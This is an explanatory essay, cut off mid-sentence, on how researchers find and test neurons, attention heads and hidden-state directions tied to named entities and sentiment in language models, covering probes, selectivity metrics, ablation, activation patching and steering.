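# Specialised neurons, attention heads and hidden states for named entities and sentiment in language models, and whether they form modules

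## The parts of a language model and what it means for one to specialise

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The text passes through the network as numbers, which researchers can record while the model runs. Some of these numbers rise and fall with one kind of content. A unit inside the network may be strongly active on the names of cities and nearly silent on everything else. Researchers tend to call such a unit specialised. They may mean only that the unit responds to cities, or they may be making a much stronger claim, such as that the model relies on the unit when it handles cities or has a separate part for them.

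Named entities and sentiment are useful test cases to compare because they behave so differently. A named entity is a particular person, place or organisation that a text refers to by name, such as Marie Curie, Paris or the World Bank. A component of the network might track the category (this is a place name) or the individual (this is Paris), and tracking one does not guarantee tracking the other. Different individuals can also share the same spelling. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives the example of Elizabeth Blackburn, the name of both a Nobel laureate and a judge in Florida. Whether "Elizabeth Blackburn won the Nobel prize" is true depends on which woman the name refers to.

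Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a word ("wonderful"), a phrase ("hardly wonderful") or a whole text, such as a hotel review that praises the breakfast but is otherwise negative. It can differ between these levels. Boleda notes, for example, that "not unhappy" does not mean "happy". A component that responds to "wonderful" in "hardly wonderful" may therefore be tracking the sentiment of the word but not of the phrase.

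### One sentence through a transformer

The standard design for language models is the transformer. Suppose the input is "Paris was wonderful". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. Here each word can be one token, though a rarer name would often be split into several. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. At this stage "Paris" gets the same vector whether it refers to the city in France, the city in Texas or Paris Hilton.

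That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position which every layer reads from and adds to. It is usually several thousand numbers wide, according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*. Three tokens make three such streams, side by side. The model has a stack of layers, and each contains a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If r is the stream at one position before a layer, then after it the stream is

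r + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP),

a running sum that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write out in full.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At "wonderful", the head computes a vector called a query from the current stream. It also computes a key and a value at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the stream at "wonderful". A head whose query matches the keys of place names would add information about Paris.

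Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing from "wonderful" can reach the stream at "Paris", which comes before it. The sentiment of the whole sentence can therefore be found only at its last token or later, and a component that shows no response at "Paris" may have had nothing to respond to yet.

Some heads have very narrow functions. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small 2019 model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". According to Boleda, certain heads respond to the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name.

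The MLP works on one position at a time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the MLP combines information the heads have brought to that position, such as the "Michael" and "Jordan" of a basketball player's name, and adds associated facts stored in its weights during training. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "wonderful" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

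Because of this design, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in its first proposition. So a component can influence the output only through what it adds to a stream. Beckmann and Queloz write that a layer adds information without erasing any, which is true of the architecture but too strong for trained models. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) studied twelve models and found that later layers tend towards neurons that detect a pattern and then add its opposite, which reduces or cancels it.

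### What a neuron is

A neuron in a transformer is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. At each token position, it computes a number from the residual stream, called its activation a, and adds a × w to the stream. The vector w is learned in training and stays the same for every input, so only a depends on the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a vector whose strength depends on the context.

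Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the 2019 model GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons.

Neurons are easily confused with the several thousand coordinates of the residual stream or of the MLP's output, but they differ in an important way. Each neuron's activation passes through its own nonlinear function, which the output coordinates lack, and this favours lining up meaningful patterns with single neurons during training. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than output coordinates.

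Older and newer models compute a neuron's activation, a, differently. In the simplest older design, the neuron multiplies each number in the stream by the matching input weight and adds up the products (a dot product). The activation is this total, or zero if the total is negative. It is therefore never below zero, and a researcher can learn a lot about the neuron from the texts that drive it highest.

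Current models mostly use gated neurons. A common type is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. A SwiGLU neuron has two vectors of input weights and so computes two dot products with the stream (after a step that rescales it). Call them the gate value g and the input value u. The activation is

a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

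For large positive g, Swish(g) is close to g itself. For negative g it is slightly negative and never falls below about −0.28. The input value u has no such floor, and that is where strong negative activations come from. Some made-up values show the four cases:

| Gate value g | Input value u | Swish(g) | Activation a | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | adds w strongly |
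| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | subtracts w strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.5 | subtracts w weakly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.5 | adds w weakly |

A gated neuron therefore has an effect when its activation is negative as well as when it is positive. The usual definition, given by Feldhus and Kopf, counts a neuron as having fired only if its activation is positive, so it leaves out the negative cases. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the open model OLMo whose vector w corresponds closely to the word "again". On 67.7 per cent of tokens, its gate value was positive and its input value was negative, so it subtracted w. In most of the cases with an obvious link to "again", such as the token "once" in "once again", both values were negative, a combination that made up only 17 per cent of the total.

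One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" to the stream when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns the John who wrote a Gospel. It does so through negative activations, adding −w. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's output clearly connects it with the name, but it is not specific to any particular John.

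Weak activations seem to matter much less than strong ones of either sign. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only some of its MLP units for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of those units' activations on every pass raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range.

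### Directions, subspaces and patches

A property may correspond to a pattern across many numbers rather than to a single neuron. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

The hidden state at one layer and one token position is a list of several thousand numbers. If it had only two, each state would be a point on a graph. The state at the last token of "Paris was wonderful" might lie at (2, 1), and the one for "Paris was dreadful" at (−3, −1). If, over many sentences, the positive states landed towards the upper right and the negative ones towards the lower left, the diagonal between those corners would be a sentiment direction. We could then read a state's sentiment by drawing a perpendicular from its point to the diagonal and measuring how far from the origin it lands, counting distances towards the lower left as negative. This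 gives 2.1 for "wonderful" and −2.8 for "dreadful". The result depends on both numbers, so a state at (3, −3) has a sentiment of zero despite its high horizontal value.

In a real model, we take a dot product instead of drawing a perpendicular, and the direction usually mixes many coordinates. A neuron's input weights determine which directions in this space it responds to, and w is the direction along which it pushes the state.

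The meaning of distance along a direction depends on the property the direction represents. Sentiment comes in degrees, so a larger value may well mean a more positive text. A text cannot be twice as much about Paris in the same sense. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the value for an entity is better understood as how strongly the input gives evidence for the entity or makes it salient.

A single line may be enough to represent a scale from negative to positive, but it is much less likely to be enough to tell a thousand cities apart. That may take several dimensions together, which form a subspace. For example, the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of three-dimensional space if the zero point is on the floor. The spot directly beneath a lamp is the part of the lamp's position that lies in that subspace.

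A hidden-state patch is all or part of the hidden state at one layer and token position, which a researcher can copy from one run of the model into another. Copying the whole state from the "dreadful" run into the "wonderful" run replaces (2, 1) with (−3, −1). This changes the sentiment and anything else that differed between the two states. A narrower patch changes only the sentiment part by moving the point along the diagonal from 2.1 to −2.8 while keeping its offset from the diagonal. The result is (−1.5, −2.5), a state that neither sentence produced. If the model then continues the text in a gloomier tone, the sentiment direction contributed to that change.

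### Three claims about a specialised part

Someone who calls a neuron, head or direction specialised for sentiment could mean that it responds selectively to sentiment, that the model uses it to handle sentiment, or that it belongs to a module for sentiment.

A part of a model responds selectively if it reacts more to one property than to everything else. The model uses that part if the part affects what the model does with the property. A part can respond selectively without being used. For example, a thermometer on a living-room wall tracks the temperature and ignores light and noise, but if the boiler runs on a timer, removing the thermometer doesn't change how the house heats up.

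A transformer's activations can contain information that the model does not use. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, where later components can read it, but each of these responds only to the directions that its own weights pick out. For example, the stream at the word "wonderful" can contain the information that Paris is a city without this affecting the next token. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, can still detect that information. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe can reach high accuracy on properties the model does not need for its task, and *Before the Choice* (2026) treats this result as a reason to distinguish what a probe can decode from what a model uses. In the terms of Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an ordinary probe identifies only what is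 decodable, and supports a claim about mechanism once someone uses the direction it found to intervene on the model.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a direct test using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large set of learned directions called features. The researchers removed equal-sized sets of features that both the probe and the model used, features that only the probe used, or features chosen at random. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing either of the other sets. Many of the features that the probe weighted therefore carried information without having much effect on the output. Because the shared features did affect it, a selective response is still a sensible place to start looking for the parts that matter.

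Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature for a named entity, the Golden Gate Bridge, that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responded selectively to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the Anthropic researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", so the feature can evidently drive the output. This experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature at normal strength, such as in an ordinary sentence about San Francisco. Testing that would require removing the feature rather than amplifying it.

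A group of components forms a module if it supports one function and can be disrupted without harming other functions. A model can use a component that does not belong to a module. The name-copying heads in GPT-2 may be an example. According to Boleda, Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that some components of the name-copying mechanism also help the model name the colour of an object described earlier in the text. Damaging those components would therefore probably harm both tasks.

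## Selective response: when a component counts as tracking a property

To measure a neuron's selectivity for names, we need a text with every name marked and a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. We can then calculate recall, the share of name tokens on which the neuron fires, and precision, the share of its firings that fall on names. We need both measures because a neuron that fires on every token has perfect recall but very poor precision, while one that fires only on "Paris" has perfect precision but almost no recall.

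### Why the rarity of a property matters

A neuron that fires on most names and only a small share of other tokens can still fire mostly on other tokens if names are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 90 per cent of name tokens and 2 per cent of all other tokens. If names are 5 per cent of the text, then 10,000 tokens contain 500 names and 9,500 other tokens. The neuron fires on 450 of the names and 190 of the others, so only about 70 per cent of its firings are on names. If names are 1 per cent of the text, the figure drops to 31 per cent.

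| Names as a share of 10,000 tokens | Firings on names | Firings on other tokens | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.46 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either is low. The neuron behaves the same way in all three rows, with a recall of 90 per cent. A researcher who tests it on equal numbers of names and other words gets the first row, where F1 is much higher than it would be on ordinary text.

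Some common scores, such as accuracy, hide the problem. Accuracy is the share of tokens on which the neuron correctly fires or stays silent. When names are 1 per cent of tokens, our neuron's accuracy is 97.9 per cent, but a neuron that never fired would score 99 per cent.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two checks on 18 such scores, using neurons from image and language models. Both checks started with a label that fitted a neuron well. In one, they deleted half of the label's marks at random, making it too narrow. In the other, they added about as many wrong marks as there were right ones, making it too broad. A useful score should fall both times. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of tokens that are names and make the neuron fire, divided by the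 number that meet at least one of those conditions). Most of the failures occurred with rare properties. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms "precision" and "recall" relative to other papers, because they treat the neuron's firing as the thing to predict.

### Finding candidates

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most. This needs no labels, but it does need a reader to interpret the passages. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) notes that the method is subjective, works poorly for neurons with several roles and cannot identify groups of neurons that work together. Other language models now do much of the reading and write descriptions of what the neurons respond to.

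The remaining methods start from a property and search for components that respond to it. One method compares activations on two sets of texts. For sentiment, we could average each neuron's activation over positive reviews and over negative reviews, then rank the neurons by the difference. A neuron that averages 3.1 on one set and 0.4 on the other would rank near the top.

A contrast between two sets of text can pick up any difference between them, including unintended ones. If the positive reviews are of hotels and the negative ones are of films, the ranking will include neurons that respond to hotels. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious version of the problem. If we compare politicians' names with other people's names, we can't tell a neuron for politicians from one for anything political, and if we compare them with random tokens,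 we can't tell it from a neuron for people in general, since few random tokens refer to people.

We can also train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. The ranking depends on how we train the probe. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) pushes most of them to zero and leaves a few neurons, while a penalty on their squares (L2) spreads the weight over neurons that carry similar information. The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations, because a neuron whose activation varies little needs a large weight to affect the probe's output. Sajjad and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the activations first.

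A sparse probe may use at most k neurons to predict a property. Setting k = 1 finds the single neuron that predicts it best. Comparing k = 1 with k = 10 shows how much the extra neurons improve the prediction.

Attention heads need a different measure, the average share of their attention that falls on names. At each position, a head's attention weights over the tokens it can attend to sum to 1. We add up the weights on names and average the total over many positions. If names are 5 per cent of those tokens, a head whose attention doesn't depend on whether a token is a name will put about 5 per cent of its attention on names. A head that puts 40 per cent on names is at eight times that baseline.

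Even then, the head may be tracking something else. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues that found heads in a translation model that focus on adjacent tokens, on grammatically related words or on rare words. Many names are rare words, so a head that focuses on rare words would probably score well on names. To rule out this explanation, we would need to measure the head's attention to rare words that are not names.

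### What a probe learns by itself

A probe can predict a property accurately even when the activations contain little information about it. For example, if "Paris" is always a name in the training data, the probe can classify it correctly by memorising the label for that word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "Paris" might always be labelled "verb". A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words, so they subtracted its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. They called the difference selectivity, but it describes the probe and its inputs rather than a neuron, so "control margin" is a clearer name.

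On ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on a control task with random labels, a margin of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the real task, at 97.3 per cent, but scored 92.8 per cent on the control task, a margin of only 4.5 points. Comparing margins instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its margin was 5.4 points larger on the second.

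In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used control tasks in an influential early search for specialised neurons. They used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, not an MLP neuron. BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads text in both directions, has 768 of these in each of 13 layers (including the initial word vectors), or 9,984 in total. They trained a linear probe on all of them and ranked them by weight. They then retrained the probe on the highest-ranked neurons, adding 1 per cent at a time, until its accuracy came within half a point of the original.

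| Tagging task in BERT | Coordinates needed | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, selected | Control margin, all | Control margin, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 96.0 | 95.9 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Meaning category, such as location | 400 (4%) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 95.0 | 95.0 | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| Detailed grammatical role | 1,500 (15%) | 92.2 | 92.4 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

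In three other models, the number of coordinates the probe used ranged from 307 for meaning categories in ELMo to 2,365, a third of the total, for grammatical roles in a transformer version of ELMo. The number also varied between properties within a task. The probe used more coordinates for organisations than for the "as" in "as tall as you".

The larger margins for the selected coordinates may come partly from using a smaller probe, since Hewitt and Liang had already found that restricting a probe's size could reduce memorisation. Comparing the top coordinates with a random selection is a better test of the ranking. Durrani and colleagues kept 20 per cent of BERT's coordinates and set the probe's other inputs to zero, without retraining it. For parts of speech, the top 20 per cent gave 90 per cent accuracy and a random 20 per cent gave 28 per cent. For grammatical roles, the figures were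 75 and 71 per cent, so the ranking was barely better than random selection. A small set of coordinates can therefore be enough for a probe even when many other sets would do nearly as well.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about a control task just because its labels are random. That objection seems right to me as far as word identity goes, because each word has a fixed label and activations carry information about which word they belong to.

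Researchers still use this comparison, and Barez and colleagues describe it in their 2026 survey. Current versions design the random labels to test for whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

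### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to MLP neurons. They tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and judged each set of neurons mainly by the probe's F1 score on held-out text.

With k = 1, they found neurons that fire almost only on French text, Go code or patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8 per cent in the smallest model and had almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the error by only 0.2 per cent.

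Other candidates looked less specialised on closer inspection. Neurons that seemed to pick out athletes by sport responded to words about the sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Many neurons in early layers separated "social security" almost perfectly from other word pairs containing either word, but also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated the phrase from nearly everything else, which none of them did alone.

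The base-rate problem also appeared in practice. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers in the probing dataset, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its firings in raw counts over the text. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron was selective, but the researchers' label was too narrow.

Later work has changed how we should read these results. Pythia uses older, ungated neurons, whereas a search among gated neurons has to treat positive and negative activations separately. F1 also requires a threshold, which discards the difference between weak and strong firing. Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores on neurons whose function they already knew and found that correlation identified the right label more reliably than F1. The feature-removal experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* makes it harder to assume, without an intervention, that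 a small probe gives a better indication of what the model uses, as Gurnee and colleagues had hoped.

### Good probes with bad rankings

When researchers use the same probe to rank neurons and to test the ranking, a high score could reflect a good ranking or just a good probe. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated these explanations by pairing each probe with different rankings. They studied hidden-state coordinates in a multilingual version of BERT, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender. One probe was linear, and the other, a Gaussian probe, assumed that each coordinate's values follow a bell curve. They tested each probe with its own ranking, the other probe's ranking, a random ranking, and versions with the order reversed.

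In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the best coordinates beat random ones and random ones beat the worst, as expected. In the rest, one probe could do better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its supposedly best coordinates. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better because it was memorising words, as its control margin showed, and sometimes did much worse because the values did not follow a bell curve.

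The remedy is to compare rankings using the same probe, or to rank without a probe. Antverg and Belinkov ranked coordinates by the difference between their averages for each label. This ranking usually did worse than the others when evaluated with a probe, but it did better when they changed the coordinates and examined the model's predictions. For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting 50 coordinates from this ranking produced the same word with a different gender in 37 per cent of predictions. The figure was 29 per cent for 50 coordinates from the linear probe's ranking, and 25 per cent for 80 from the Gaussian probe's. For very small k, Gurnee and colleagues offer an alternative, a search that provably finds the best set for the probe's objective. This solves the selection problem but doesn't correct any bias in the data.

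### Meanings that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 in BERT's final layer. The top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion about what the coordinate tracks.

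The same thing happened with other coordinates. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions had patterns about as often as coordinates did, in 82 per cent of cases, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a coordinate was special.

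Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space of hidden states, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be similar, whatever that direction represents in other datasets.

Some patterns appeared in all four datasets. The researchers divided sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of coordinate-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four, but that is still much more than chance would produce.

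Their remedy is to test an interpretation on several datasets. Their random directions are an equally useful comparison, because a proposed sentiment neuron should do better than a random direction. These results concern coordinates and whole sentences. MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion, but they can still produce it. For example, one early Pythia neuron responds to many unrelated phrases, but 16 of its top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens were fragments of German words beginning "Schönhe".

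### What weaker activations do

Even with varied data, the top examples cover only a tiny part of a neuron's activity. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much that part matters in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by removing each neuron in turn and recording how the network's performance changed on every image. The 0.2 per cent of images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but it also responded at lower levels to animals that looked like dogs, which the top images would not have shown.

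*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a hidden-state coordinate in Llama-3.2-3B, studied on news articles. Within the coordinate's range for science and technology stories, examples near the middle were about subjects such as computer chips. Those near the top also involved business, and those near the bottom mixed in sport and world news. Suppressing only one category's range of values did less damage to other categories than suppressing the whole coordinate.

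Haider and colleagues also found that the 30 per cent of GPT-2's coordinates most active on positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the 30 per cent most active on negative reviews. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30 per cent. They take this as a sign that the coordinates have several meanings, but a coordinate that is highly active on all text would also appear in both groups. High activation on positive reviews is evidence of selectivity for positive sentiment only if activation on negative reviews is lower.

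This is consistent with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that weak activations matter little, because strong activations still cover far more text than the top twenty examples.

The remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) does this by explaining separate bands of activation, and Oikarinen and Weng do it by describing a neuron as a weighted sum that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Mixing top examples with random ones is a common compromise, but it isn't enough. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation on an equal mix of the two, it no longer reliably detected labels that were too broad.

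### What a claim of selectivity should report

"This neuron responds to names" is too vague to check. A well-supported claim specifies the component, its type (MLP neuron, hidden-state coordinate or attention head) and which sign of its activation matters. It also defines the property and describes the comparison texts that lack it. These texts should include names of people and other capitalised words for a place-name neuron, and neutral and opposite-sentiment texts on the same subjects for a sentiment neuron.

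A claim that a component tracks a property should include precision and recall at a stated threshold, how common the property is in the text, and a measure that covers the full range of activations. These figures should come from data not used to choose the component, and from more than one kind of text. If a probe was used to choose the component, the claim should also include the probe's control margin and its score with randomly chosen components.

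A good report on the imaginary neuron from the start of this section might read as follows. In encyclopedia articles, where 5 per cent of tokens are names, the neuron fires (activation above 1) on 90 per cent of names and 2 per cent of other tokens, so 70 per cent of its firings are on names. Most of its other firings are on capitalised words at the start of sentences. In novels, where 1 per cent of tokens are names, the two firing rates are the same, but only 31 per cent of its firings are on names.

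## Causal role: when the model uses the component

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour. To test this, a researcher changes the component's activation while the model is running, lets the later layers respond, and compares the output with an unaltered run. The result applies only to the behaviour and texts tested, and the effect is usually partial. For example, after a neuron is removed, the model may still give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, but by a smaller margin.

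### Measuring the change

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that after the text "I loved this film. Overall it was very", the model gives "good" a logit of 14 and "bad" a logit of 11, a difference of 3. If removing a neuron changes the logits to 12 and 11.5, the difference falls to 0.5.

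Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. It cancels out the effect of components that raise both words' logits equally. Logits also suit the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs, whereas the same increase in the logit difference can change a probability by very different amounts. If "good" and "bad" were the only possible tokens, raising the difference from 0 to 2 would raise the probability of "good" from 50 to 88 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 6 would add less than two percentage points. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when the model's top answer does.

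The logit difference can improve when an intervention only damages the model. On a negative review, the logits might be 11 for "good" and 14 for "bad", a difference of −3. An intervention that damages the model and leaves both logits at 10 moves the difference to 0, which looks like half of a full reversal to 3. Reporting the two logits separately would show that both fell.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution in one of several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a positive review, 1 on a matching negative review, and 2 on average over a large body of text. On the positive review, zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to 2, and swapped-value ablation sets it to its value on another input, here the negative review's 1.

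Zero has no special meaning for a neuron whose activation is usually around 2, and the neuron may rarely take that value. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average activation, which keeps its typical contribution and removes whatever is particular to this text. Swapping in the activation from another input produces a more realistic state, which is why Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, prefer it to zeroing. However, swapping tests only what differs between the two inputs.

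Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. If m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two matched texts, Δ is the second activation minus the first, and v is the value the researcher imposes, then the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The original activation has a dose of +1 and the swapped one a dose of −1. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two texts. For our neuron, m = 2 and Δ = −2:

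| Intervention | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 0 |
| Swapped value | 1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |
| Multiplying by −3 | −9 | −11 |

Zero ablation therefore removes the neuron's information about sentiment and also pushes its activation further than a negative review would. Mean ablation can do the same. On another pair of reviews, with activations of 3 and 2.8, setting the neuron to 2 is a dose of −9. Although 2 is an ordinary value for this neuron, the change is much larger than the difference between the two reviews' activations. An average effect over many texts can thus combine interventions of very different strengths.

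### Patching between paired inputs

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to get the normal output. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context. Repeating the test across layers, positions and components shows where information about the landmark affects the output.

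An experiment can copy activations in either direction between a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and an altered run, which does not. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show that tests which restore a component's output can disagree with tests which disrupt it. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". In the altered run, random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's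 output does, because that activation already reflects both words. In the original run, disrupting either output breaks the behaviour. A late component may therefore be sufficient only because it carries a result that other components computed.

The choice of texts matters just as much. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that tell the two people apart. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this swap will miss components that respond equally to any political leader, or that make the model answer with a country. For the same reason, testing whether the model uses a neuron that responds to names in general requires a pair in which only one text contains a name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the way the text is altered could change the conclusions, so repeating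 the experiment with different ones is a further check.

A directional patch changes the hidden state along one direction only. If h is the current state, h′ is the state from the other run and d is a direction of length 1, the new state is

h + ((h′ − h) · d) d.

The formula moves h by the distance between the two states along d. Directional ablation works the same way but replaces the value along d with zero or an average. Both methods can show that a particular direction matters.

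Patching along any direction will have some effect, so a random direction is a useful comparison. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this on simple film reviews. Patching along a random direction shifted the logit difference by 0.4 per cent, compared with at least 62.7 per cent for their sentiment directions.

A random direction is not a strict enough control if the researchers trained their own direction to maximise the patch's effect. Training may produce a direction that changes the answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports evidence of this. When the researchers copied a whole state and held the attention weights fixed, 90 per cent of the effect remained, but the extra effects of trained directions came largely through changes in attention at the position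 where the model gives its answer. A large effect from a trained direction is more convincing if copying the whole state works through the same route.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, or holds a component at a chosen activation. It doesn't require a second text. It can show that a component is enough to influence the output at a given strength, but not that the model relies on the component in ordinary text, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature illustrated.

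Varying the strength of an intervention helps test whether the model uses a component. Tigges and colleagues (2023) added increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction while the model continued a positive review. The continuations gradually became more negative and stayed coherent. The researchers worried about pushing the model into unnatural states, but the smoothness of the change somewhat reassured them. I think an effect within the direction's normal range is better evidence of ordinary use than a dramatic effect far beyond it.

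### Attribution patching

Patching every neuron separately takes a separate run for each one, which is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient of the logit difference, which is how fast the difference changes as a neuron's activation rises slightly. The estimate for each neuron is

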